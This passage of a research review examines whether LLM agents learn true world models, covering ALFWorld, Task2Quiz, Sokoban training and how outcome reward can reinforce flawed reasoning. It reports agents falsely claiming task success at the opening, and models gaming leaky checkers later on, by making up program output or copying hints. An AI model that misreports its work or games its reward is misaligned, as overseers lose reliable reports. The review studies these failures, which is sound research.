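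The share was 45–48% in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check and change the state. Independent checks might discourage false reports, but Advani warns that telecom was the only domain of this kind and differs in other ways. Keyword patterns sorted the closing messages and left a fifth of the failures unclassified. In a sample of 200 classified cases, human labels agreed with the patterns in 91.5%.

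Advani also found false reports in 75.8% of 1,879 failed attempts on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The AppWorld labels came from a status field that the agent filled in, so they did not depend on wording. But the models were older, such as GPT-4o, and the sample was limited to attempts that ended with a report, from two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. False reports can come from the same kind of error as spurious successes. In this error, the agent predicts that its action will work and treats the prediction as an observation.

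### A script that solves ALFWorld

If an agent can succeed with many different false world models, a high success rate may reveal little about the model it has. The best-documented example is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which has six types of household task, such as heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. It sets aside 134 "unseen" games, which have the same rules as the training games but take place in new rooms with different layouts. The agent usually has to search drawers, cabinets and other containers for the object. When an action fails, the environment returns only "Nothing happens".

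The best trained agents now complete about 90% of the games. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) uses a script, Patrol, to test whether this success rate shows that the agents watch what happens and keep track of the house. Patrol does very little of either.

Patrol uses a table of how often each kind of object lay in each kind of place in the training games. In a new game, it searches places for the object from most to least frequent, opening any that are closed and checking only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a fixed routine for the type of task. For example, when asked to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, it looks in three cabinets, finds the bowl in the third and finishes the task in ten steps.

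The Patrol script solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3%, even though it has access to state information that players do not get. Patrol also solved 138 of 140 games set in familiar rooms. In one of the two it lost, it ran out of steps because the ladle was on the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in its search order.

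Patrol can solve the games without reading the description of the room. At every step, the agents in this study receive a list of permitted actions, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A version of Patrol that read only this list also solved all 134 unseen games.

These wins are not spurious, because the script never predicts a false state and its search order reflects real regularities in where things are. But an agent could get a perfect score with hardly any world model, so an agent that scores 90% could have a good model, a false one or almost none.

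#### What the trained agents use

Chen and Chen then tested six open models with a set of disturbances called LOOKOUT. The table shows the share of unseen games that the two strongest models solved. These were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, both trained on the game with GiGPO, a reinforcement-learning method that assigns credit to individual steps as well as whole attempts.

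| Condition | 7B agent | 1.5B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8% | 79.1% |
| Every observation emptied | 74.6% | 52.2% |
| Action list offers to take the object everywhere | 83.6% | 61.2% |
| Both of the above | 23.9% | 25.4% |
| 30% of manipulations have no effect | 87.3% | 67.2% |
| True hint about the object's location | 99.3% | 91.8% |
| False hint about the object's location | 64.9% | 61.9% |

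The 74.6% is less alarming than it looks because an agent with empty observations still has the true action list, which is enough for the script to win every game. The drop to 23.9% is not evidence of a false world model either. With the observations gone and the list corrupted, the agent has no information about where the object is, and even an excellent model of households would help only a little. The script that reads only the list fell to 18.7% when the list was corrupted.

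The 7B agent largely ignored feedback that an action had failed. Chen and Chen replaced the feedback after successful actions with "Nothing happens", which would make an agent that used the feedback try again. On a scale from 0 (ignores the change) to 1 (responds fully), the agent scored 0.03. When 30% of its manipulations really did have no effect, it repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still won most games because it recovered when a later step in its routine turned out to be impossible. Recovering this way took 7.4 extra steps per game.

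The original script, which never checks its actions, fell to 33.6% under the same conditions. It returned to 100% with one added rule to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens".

The trained agent therefore acts as if its manipulations always work. This was true, or nearly true, in training, so ignoring the feedback was harmless there. Chen and Chen note that the agents may fail these tests simply because they never met such disturbances in training. To find out, they suggest training a comparison agent on disturbed games. If that agent learned to respond, the original agents' failure would be due to their limited experience rather than an inability to use feedback.

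The experiment is also limited because each agent played each game only once and none had trained without the action list. Every agent scored zero when the list was removed, but Chen and Chen do not treat this as evidence of poor perception, because the list also supplies the exact names that commands require. Without it, the 7B agent typed "coffee table 1" for an object that the game calls "coffeetable 1".

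### Completing tasks and knowing the environment

Another approach is to ask the agent what it knows. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz, in which an agent carries out tasks in a text adventure, then answers questions about the place it explored. The benchmark has 30 environments with 3 to 20 rooms each, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. An algorithm chooses tasks that together take the agent through as much of each environment as possible.

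The questions cover where objects are, which rooms connect, the direction from one room to another, which key fits which lock, and properties such as whether a box is locked. Each question has prerequisites, the minimum the agent must have done to be able to know the answer. For example, to know where an apple is, the agent must have reached the room with the apple. If the agent has not met the prerequisites, the correct answer is "non-answerable". The quiz score is the share of all questions answered correctly, including the non-answerable ones.

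When both models had their full history in the prompt, GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but did worse on the quiz.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68.75% | 34.38% | −34.37 |
| Quiz, all questions | 50.23% | 58.55% | +8.32 |
| Location | 62.52% | 63.38% | +0.86 |
| Connections | 51.66% | 69.87% | +18.21 |
| Direction | 45.68% | 58.90% | +13.22 |
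| Keys and locks | 43.53% | 44.30% | +0.77 |
| Properties | 35.93% | 43.65% | +7.72 |

Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that "doing is different from knowing". But the scoring could produce this reversal even if GPT-5.1 had more knowledge. An agent that stayed in its first room and answered "non-answerable" to almost every question would get close to full marks, because almost every question would be unanswerable for it.

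A less extreme example uses invented numbers but gives scores close to the real ones. Suppose agent A explores enough to make 80% of the questions answerable, gets 55% of those right, and correctly declines 30% of the rest. Its score is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.50. Agent B explores less, so only 50% of the questions are answerable. It gets 45% of those right and correctly declines 72% of the rest, so its score is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.585. Agent B scores higher even though it can correctly state only 22.5% of the facts, compared with 44% for agent A.

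The breakdown by question type fits this explanation. Qwen3-32B's lead is largest on connections and direction, the two types on which, according to the researchers' analysis, models often score by answering "non-answerable". On location, where agents have usually seen what they need, the two models score almost the same. Qwen3-32B also got the highest quiz score of all, 60.29%, with a memory system that cut its task completion to 18.30%.

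An agent that fails a task may have wandered through more rooms than one that went straight to the goal, which would make more questions answerable. Other results fit this explanation less well. GLM-4.6 also completed fewer tasks when it used memory systems, but its quiz score fell. Qwen3-32B also leads on properties, where models did badly on answerable and unanswerable questions alike. The researchers chart accuracy for the two groups separately but don't give the numbers, so the scoring is a plausible but unproven explanation for much of the reversal. A fairer test would give both models the same record of exploration and ask only questions answerable from it.

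Results for a single model are less prone to this problem, but not free of it. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy environments and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score changed comparatively little. But the quiz mostly tests knowledge of the state, such as where a key is, and does not test whether the agent can predict what an action will do. An agent that does not know a fact also has not necessarily based its plan on a false one.

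### Right plans with wrong reasoning

The most direct way to look for spurious successes is to check the reasoning behind plans that work. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics* with small language models (about 380 million parameters) that they trained from scratch to find paths through 30×30 mazes. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first, so the models learned to write out a search and then a path. Because the steps of A* have an exact meaning, a program could replay each written search and detect any illegal step, such as exploring a wall square.

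| Training mazes | Test mazes | Valid paths | Valid paths with an invalid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same type | 79.9% | 2.3% |
| Random walls | Same type | 56.2% | 18.9% |
| No loops, limited length | Same range of lengths | 67.8% | 12.1% |
| No loops, limited length | Much longer searches | 16.2% | 48.2% |

The last column gives the share of valid paths, not of all attempts, that followed a search with at least one error. On the hardest mazes, this share was nearly half. The model rarely solved those mazes, so the errors were not harmless overall.

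Not every case in that column is a spurious success. Some illegal steps are bookkeeping errors, such as closing the same square twice, and involve no false belief about the maze. The paths also may not have depended on the written searches. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on searches copied from unrelated mazes, the models never wrote a valid search but found about as many paths. A path that does not depend on the written search fails condition 3, even if the search is wrong.

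Premise 4 is therefore true of some successes. Models have won games of TurnBench-MS, and a level of the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, while holding false theories of the rules. Shu and colleagues' evidence consists of success rates, so we don't know how many of a whole-plan agent's successes in Sokoban are of this kind. They would be fairly easy to count wherever the agent writes down the positions it expects, because a program can replay the plan and compare those positions with the real ones.

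## How reward for the outcome can strengthen a false prediction

Premise 5 is that training makes the agent more likely to repeat the false predictions behind a successful plan. Whether this happens depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit across a rollout and on what other kinds of reasoning the agent tries.

### One score for every token

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability π(y | q) that a model answers a prompt q with the rollout y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

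log π(y | q) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

A policy-gradient algorithm samples G rollouts and changes the model's weights in the direction

(1/G) · Σᵢ Âᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | q).

The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | q) is the change of weights that raises the probability of rollout i fastest. The advantage Âᵢ measures how much better that rollout scored than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and sets

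Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Full implementations also limit how far a single update can go.)

A rollout's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the advantage Âᵢ multiplies the gradient of every token in rollout i. Suppose four of eight rollouts solve the small Sokoban board, and one of the four is the faulty agent's five-move plan. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the five-move plan, including the false statement that the player is still at (2,2) after the push. A rollout that predicts every state correctly but fails because of a careless last move has an advantage of −1 on all of its true predictions.

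Shu and colleagues used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward from the text so far, so the advantage can differ from one token to the next. But the critic also learns from rewards alone, so it can assign a lower value to a false prediction only if failure tends to follow that prediction.

Even developers who check carefully for cheating before giving a reward may leave the reasoning unscored. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a judge model that inspected programs that had passed their tests and cancelled the reward when it found cheating. The judge was given only the final change to the code. The developers monitored the reasoning of the model being trained for signs of cheating but did not reward or penalise that reasoning.

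### Three world models in competition

Suppose an LLM attempts the same puzzle many times, using one of three world models in each rollout. Some rollouts use the right model. Some use wrong model A, which still often leads to a working plan. Most use wrong model B, which rarely does.

| World model | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Advantage | Share × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 90% | +0.57 | +0.057 |
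| Wrong model A | 30% | 60% | +0.27 | +0.081 |
| Wrong model B | 60% | 10% | −0.23 | −0.138 |

The advantage in the table is each model's success rate minus the mean success rate of 33%. (Dividing by σ would scale all three advantages by the same factor.) Wrong model A has a positive advantage because most of the other rollouts do worse.

As a simplification, let each share change at a rate equal to share times advantage. Biologists use the same rule, the replicator equation, for competing types in a population. The right model then grows fastest for its size, but A starts out three times as common and at first gains more share, 0.081 against 0.057. Solving the equation gives the later course:

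| Stage | Right model | Wrong model A | Wrong model B | Mean success | Successes that use a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 30% | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| A at its peak | 35% | 44% | 21% | 60% | 48% |
| A back at its starting share | 68% | 30% | 2% | 79% | 23% |
| A down to 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 87% | 7% |

Once the mean success rate passes 60%, which is A's own rate, A is worse than average and becomes less common. If training stops before the third row, A is more common than it was at the start.

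This recovery depends on the agent trying the right reasoning often enough. If the right model starts at one rollout in 10,000, with B still twice as common as A, then A climbs to 98% before it begins to fall, and the right model takes about seven times as long to overtake it. Even this is optimistic, because the equation treats shares as continuous. With 256 rollouts per update, as in Shu and colleagues' training, a rollout using the right model would appear about once in 39 updates. Meanwhile, nearly every rollout uses A, so the mean is close to 60%, A's advantage is close to zero, and its share barely changes.

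If A instead succeeds as often as the right model in training, both have the same advantage, so B disappears while A stays three times as common as the right model, at 75% to 25%. This case matters most for Shu and colleagues' claim because the error doesn't reduce success in training but can still cause failure elsewhere. On the small Sokoban board, for example, the faulty five-move plan and the correct four-move plan both succeed every time. Adding boards on which the faulty plan fails would make their rewards differ.

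### The argument that outcome reward favors correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that outcome reward discourages false reasoning even though the reward never measures reasoning. The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as comparing a maths answer with an answer key, determines the reward.

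Let x be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, c the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and w the same chance for wrong reasoning. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- Correct reasoning succeeds more often than wrong reasoning, so c > w.
- The group of rollouts is large enough to give a stable mean and contains both successes and failures.

The mean reward is then μ = x·c + (1 − x)·w. Subtracting it from each success rate gives the average advantage, apart from the division by σ:

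- correct reasoning: c − μ = (1 − x)(c − w), which is positive
- wrong reasoning: w − μ = −x(c − w), which is negative

On average, each update therefore raises the share of correct reasoning.

The three-model example satisfies the theorem's condition. Wrong reasoning accounts for 90% of rollouts, and 24% of all rollouts use wrong reasoning and succeed, so its success rate w is 0.27, far below the right model's 0.90. Its average advantage is −0.06, and its total share falls from 90% to 65% by the time A peaks, as the theorem predicts. But A's share grows from 30% to 44% over the same period. The theorem treats all wrong reasoning as one class, and that class shrinks because B loses more than A gains.

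Wen and colleagues also expect w to fall during training, which would widen the gap between c and w and speed up the improvement. In the example, w instead rises from 0.27 to 0.44 at A's peak and then towards 0.60, because training removes the least successful wrong reasoning first. The remaining errors do the least harm in training, and the pressure against them is weaker. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their first assumption may not always hold. A bias from earlier training might happen to produce right answers, and RLVR could then reinforce it.

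Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For evidence, they introduced a stricter version that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the same model after RLVR on maths. A smaller model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times. By ordinary Pass@k, the original model caught up with the trained one as k grew. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, for every k up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

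When they repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily but slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. These results support the theorem's claim about correct reasoning as a whole, but do not show whether particular errors became more common during training.

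### When the reward itself is wrong

Other researchers have studied what happens when training rewards wrong answers. These are easier to track than errors in reasoning, because a better check can identify every one.

A reward can be correct even when the agent succeeded through bad reasoning. In their survey *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) count a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a checking error only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. When the faulty Sokoban agent wins, the box is on the goal, so improving the goal check would not change the agent's reward.

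Another difference is that false rewards can make a model worse at its training task. A true outcome reward should not do this overall, because it favors whatever succeeds more often. The harm from a false world model would then appear mainly in other environments. Studies of false rewards can therefore show how errors spread, but their figures for lost performance do not apply to Shu and colleagues' agents.

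#### Which errors spread

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. In some runs the checker also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", they wrote something like a program and made up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Random checking errors at moderate rates mostly just slowed learning, because a model cannot learn to trigger them.

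To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The result depended largely on how common the phrase was before training and on its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have had under a correct checker. A phrase that tended to accompany wrong answers caused collapse if it was common and died out if it was rare. Phrases that tended to accompany right answers usually spread even if they were rare, and accuracy levelled off.

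These are the same two quantities as in the three-model example, where A spreads because it is fairly common and does better than average. A false prediction can also spread because it appears alongside good moves, even if it doesn't help produce them.

#### Errors that persist without growing

The errors in that experiment were deliberately easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. MBPP checks each program with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or a stricter set of about 105 tests per task as the reward. The main comparison was preregistered.

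The model trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other version, but on new tasks the two differed by only 0.20 points. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests, about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the stricter tests.

Programs that failed the stricter tests made up about 15% of rewarded attempts both early and late in training. The untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and on the task with the largest persistent group of wrong programs, all 55 were different. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones. A follow-up with two other small models and twice as many steps also found no increase in the share of wrong programs, although for one of the models the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

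This resembles the case in which A and the right model succeed equally often. If right and wrong programs both pass the tests for a task, they get the same advantage, so the reward does not distinguish between them. The effect is also milder than the one in premise 5, because the errors persisted but did not become more common among the successes.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the internal activations of OLMo-2-1B. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of the model's RLVR training, scoring 0.80–0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training seems to have affected how the model represents mistakes less than it affected which reasoning the model used. But the study tested only one small model, whose accuracy on school maths rose only from 58.0% to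 61.3%.

#### Why equal reward can still favor an error

Under the replicator equation, two equally successful kinds of reasoning stay at a fixed ratio. In a real network the ratio might not stay fixed, because all responses depend on the same weights, so an update that favors one kind also affects the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when wrong responses become more likely relative to correct ones that earn the same reward.

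They divide responses into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the checker accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). The share of H among accepted responses is q. For each group, s is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, or roughly the direction in which the weights must move to make that group more common. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

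The first term is positive if a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so common errors tend to become more common.

In the simplest case, the model has one independent parameter for each group, and the condition reduces to q > 1/2. The more common kind of accepted response then becomes even more common. So if A succeeded as often as the right model, it would rise above 75% rather than stay there.

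Moya and colleagues also produced an extreme case by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on equal numbers of correct and copied answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

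The researchers prove that the prompts, responses and rewards in the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so detecting the errors takes extra information. When they gave the training process the true verdict on a quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the updates accordingly, accuracy rose to 95.2%. If an agent writes down the states it predicts, the training process could check them against the real states, which the environment computes anyway when it executes the plan.

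### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Studies of maths problems come closer to premise 5, because they examine correct answers that earn a reward despite flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check correct answers from three other models, and found invalid steps in 20–40% of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its correct answers still contained flawed reasoning throughout training.

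Since the number of correct answers grew while the share of them reached by flawed reasoning stayed constant, such answers became more common among all attempts. In the three-model example, successes based on a wrong model likewise rise from 24% to 29% of all rollouts by A's peak. Flawed reasoning overall may still have become rarer, because these figures leave out the reasoning behind wrong answers.

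But outcome reward often does improve reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the share with flawed reasoning fell instead, though they used a larger model and a different judge, and either difference could matter. Judging reasoning is also hard. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical and flag trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, a 2025 study of probability problems, found that RLVR reduced mistakes in derivation, copying and arithmetic more than training on worked examples did.

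Reward may also fail to strengthen the reasoning that earned it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models on maths. Each model initially solved some problems less than 10% of the time. On 17–30% of these problems, depending on the model, success stayed below 10% even though training had rewarded some correct answers.

In the model the researchers examined most closely, the reasoning behind those correct answers stayed poor, while the reasoning on hard problems that the model did learn improved. One question asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region. The model described a flat square, calculated its area as 256, and multiplied by an unjustified 1/8 to get 32, the correct answer. Rewarding such lucky answers did not make them frequent. The researchers found that the updates from these answers had little in common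 with the updates from other problems, so learning on one did not carry over to the other.

#### Penalising flawed successes

If outcome reward helps to preserve flawed reasoning, penalising that reasoning should reduce it. Ding and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a sound success, 0 for a flawed success and −1 for a failure. Early in training, when failures outnumber sound successes, a flawed success is still better than average, so training reinforces it and the model can build on it. Later, when sound successes outnumber failures, a flawed success is worse than average. Models trained this way made fewer reasoning errors and scored higher on competition maths. In an earlier trial, they treated flawed successes as complete failures, which also improved the final results but slowed the early gains.

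In the three-model example, if the judge never made mistakes, this scheme would give an average reward of 0.8 to the right model, −0.4 to A and −0.9 to B. A's share would still grow at first, but it would peak at 32% instead of 44%.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar benefit from scoring the whole derivation against a rubric. "Miracle steps", in which a model jumps to the right answer without a valid argument, fell from 175 cases to 50. Cases where the model ignored the conditions for using an operation fell from 232 to 113.

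#### An experiment with checkable transitions

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used a task closer to internal simulation than maths, where solutions do not contain predicted states of an environment. Their result counts against premise 5. They trained a small language model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules. For example, if a rule links b to dff, the model may shorten dff to b. At each step it writes the action and the resulting string, then continues from that string, much as an agent simulates a plan. The reward depended only on the format and whether the last symbol was correct, but a program could check every step afterwards.

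Many puzzles needed more steps than the length limit allowed, so the model had to find shortcuts. Some were valid, such as shortening bae directly to a, because ae shortens to c and bc shortens to a. Others were false because no combination of rules gave the result the model wrote. GRPO made the valid shortcuts much more common and kept the false ones rare. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only its own successful rollouts, produced many more false ones.

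The difference comes from how the two methods use failures. Suppose n of G rollouts succeed, and a certain step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. The total push that GRPO gives to that step is proportional to

k₊/n − k₋/(G − n).

A false step becomes more common only if it appears in a larger fraction of the successes than of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains on every false step that appears in a success, whereas GRPO also counts how often the same step appears in failures. In the three-model example, model A initially accounts for 55% of successes and 18% of failures, so it becomes more common. It peaks when it accounts for 44% of both.

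Abdulsalam and colleagues first trained the rewriting model on correct transitions, an advantage that an agent in an unfamiliar game may lack. GRPO could suppress false steps only because they were more common in failed attempts. On Sokoban boards where the false belief that a player stays put during a push ruins the plan, GRPO would discourage that belief in the same way. On a board where a wall blocks the extra step, it would not, and if most other attempts there failed, training would make the false prediction more common.

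## Training on whole plans compared with training on feedback

Premise 6 is that the false predictions an agent learns in training make it fail in unseen environments. Shu and colleagues support this by comparing whole-plan training with interactive training. If false predictions cause whole-plan agents to fail on new boards, interactively trained agents should fail less often, because they see the real results of their moves.

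### The experiment

Shu and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B-Own, a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained further on private data. They then trained it with PPO in Sokoban, Maze and Taxi, either on whole plans or interactively. Their Sokoban has separate commands for walking and pushing, but the boards work as described above.

Each model attempted 256 held-out puzzles per environment, eight times each, so each score is an average over 2,048 attempts. Every model had to write its complete plan in a single turn, so the interactively trained models had to simulate the whole task internally, as the whole-plan models did. The comparison shows what each kind of training taught the models, but not how much feedback helps an agent during a task.

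The table gives success rates in percent. WMAct is Shu and colleagues' own version of interactive training.

| Test | No training | Whole-plan | Interactive | WMAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, standard | 3.29 | 49.12 | 64.21 | 78.57 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 0.84 | 2.34 | 41.26 | 52.68 |
| Sokoban, third box | 1.39 | 0.35 | 46.83 | 49.90 |
| Maze, 11×11 | 1.95 | 75.04 | 83.74 | 88.14 |
| Maze, 15×15 | 0.20 | 26.51 | 36.52 | 50.59 |
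| Taxi | 5.60 | 38.92 | 39.16 | 62.16 |

The interactive model kept 64–73% of its standard Sokoban score on the two harder boards, while the whole-plan model kept 5% on the larger board and less than 1% with a third box. A later table in the paper swaps the interactive model's two harder-board scores from the main results, but this doesn't change the 64–73% range.

The other two environments give premise 6 much less support. In Maze, both models lost just under 50 percentage points. Shu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B without training it on mazes, and it fell from 72.27% to 28.52%, almost exactly as the whole-plan model did. A drop of this size may simply reflect how much harder the larger mazes are. In Taxi, the two kinds of training did equally well, and there was no harder version to test. The case for premise 6 therefore depends on Sokoban, where mistakes are often irreversible.

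On boards with a third box, the model's success rate fell from 1.39% to 0.35% after whole-plan training. That is a drop from about 28 successes to 7 in 2,048 attempts, so a few puzzles could account for the difference.

The starting model is also unusual in that it solved 85% of the AIME 2024 maths competition problems but only 2% of the standard mazes. The public version of Qwen3-8B solved 64% of the mazes, and Shu and colleagues do not explain the gap. Given its maths ability, the starting model may have failed at the mazes because of something other than a poor world model, such as the required answer format, and some of the gains from training may come from fixing that.

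### How WMAct works

WMAct has a remedy for each of two problems that Shu and colleagues saw in ordinary interactive training. Agents tried many pointless actions, and they relied on feedback to finish the task instead of learning to predict what would happen.

The first remedy multiplies the outcome reward by the share of actions that were effective, meaning that they changed the state:

R_scaled = R_outcome × N_eff/N,

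where N is the number of actions in the attempt and N_eff is the number of effective ones. On the small Sokoban board, the faulty agent's five-move plan includes one step into a wall, so it earns 4/5 of the reward. The correct four-move plan earns all of it, so the reward now favors the accurate prediction over the false one.

This works only because the agent's error wastes a move. The agent whose two errors cancel out writes the four-move solution and still gets the full reward. An agent that walks back and forth before solving the puzzle also loses no reward, because each of those steps changes the player's position.

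The second remedy gradually lowers the number of turns the agent may take. After every τ rounds of training, the new limit is

L_max = (L̄ + L′_max)/2,

where L̄ is the average number of turns in recent attempts and L′_max is the largest number. Suppose the limit is 30 and the agent averages 10 turns but uses all 30 on some puzzles. The new limit is 20. If the average then falls to 6 while some puzzles still take 20 turns, the next limit is 13. The limit can never rise, because no attempt can use more turns than the current limit allows. As it falls, the agent has to plan more moves in each turn and predict their results without looking.

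Shu and colleagues added the two remedies one at a time in Sokoban. Their results are in the table that swaps the interactive model's scores on the harder boards.

| Training | Standard | Larger board | Third box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-plan | 49.12 | 2.34 | 0.35 |
| Interactive | 64.21 | 46.83 | 41.26 |
| Interactive, scaled reward | 73.68 | 50.78 | 48.05 |
| Interactive, scaled reward and falling limit (WMAct) | 78.57 | 52.68 | 49.90 |

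On the harder boards, more than three quarters of WMAct's advantage over whole-plan training comes from interactive training itself. The falling limit adds only about two points there, and its benefit depends on the schedule. When the researchers lowered the limit every 150 rounds instead of WMAct's usual 100, the model scored 49.95% on the larger board and 44.24% with a third box, which is worse than with no falling limit. They report no repeated training runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. A fixed penalty for every step, a common way to discourage wasted moves, did worse than the falling limit on all three kinds of board.

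#### Whether the model internalises what it sees

Shu and colleagues argue that WMAct makes the model internalise the environment's dynamics, so that it can predict what it previously had to observe. During training, the model's single-turn success rate approached its multi-turn rate. They call this strong evidence, but the falling limit on turns would bring the two rates together anyway, because it makes the multi-turn task increasingly like the single-turn one. The high single-turn scores on held-out boards are better evidence, though they show that the model learned to plan without feedback, not that its predictions became more accurate.

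Interactive training did not improve the single-turn performance of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the way it did for the main model. Shu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked habits such as reflection and self-correction, and so treated each result as an isolated event instead of evidence about the rules. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also started with no single-turn successes in Sokoban or Maze. Still, the result shows that seeing the true outcome of every turn is not enough for a model to learn to plan without that feedback.

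WMAct training in Sokoban also improved scores on general benchmarks. The largest gain was on HMMT25 (competition maths problems), from 63.44% to 68.49%. The score on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) rose from 59.91% to 62.15%. Shu and colleagues did not report these scores for the whole-plan model, so the gains could come from reinforcement learning on puzzles in general rather than from interaction.

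### Strong models can plan in a single turn

Shu and colleagues also gave the Sokoban boards to several leading models of 2025, again with only one turn.

| Model | Standard | Larger board | Third box |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 98.83 | 90.23 | 85.16 |
| GPT-5 | 96.88 | 91.41 | 87.89 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 83.20 | 69.14 | 62.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.94 | 34.77 | 29.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.72 | 17.19 | 20.31 |
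| GPT-4o | 1.95 | 0 | 0 |

Internal simulation can therefore succeed on harder boards. But these scores do not show that whole-plan training is harmless, because the developers have not disclosed all of the models' training, which may have included interactive tasks.

High scores on these boards also do not carry over to every form of Sokoban. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces the game to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between. The agent only has to move in one direction the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B became much less reliable when the solution needed more than about 25 moves. They often miscounted the squares, and in long corridors they sometimes repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

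*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports success rates of 34% for GPT-5 and 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash over a range of corridor lengths. On Shu and colleagues' boards, GPT-5 did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two tests seem to measure partly different abilities.

Newer models have improved on related puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested models on several kinds of puzzle, including finding the shortest path through a 30×30 maze. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the puzzles they were given. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26% of 50 mazes, with one attempt at each. That figure understates how often it could reach the goal, because valid paths that weren't the shortest counted as failures.

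### Other explanations for the drop in Sokoban

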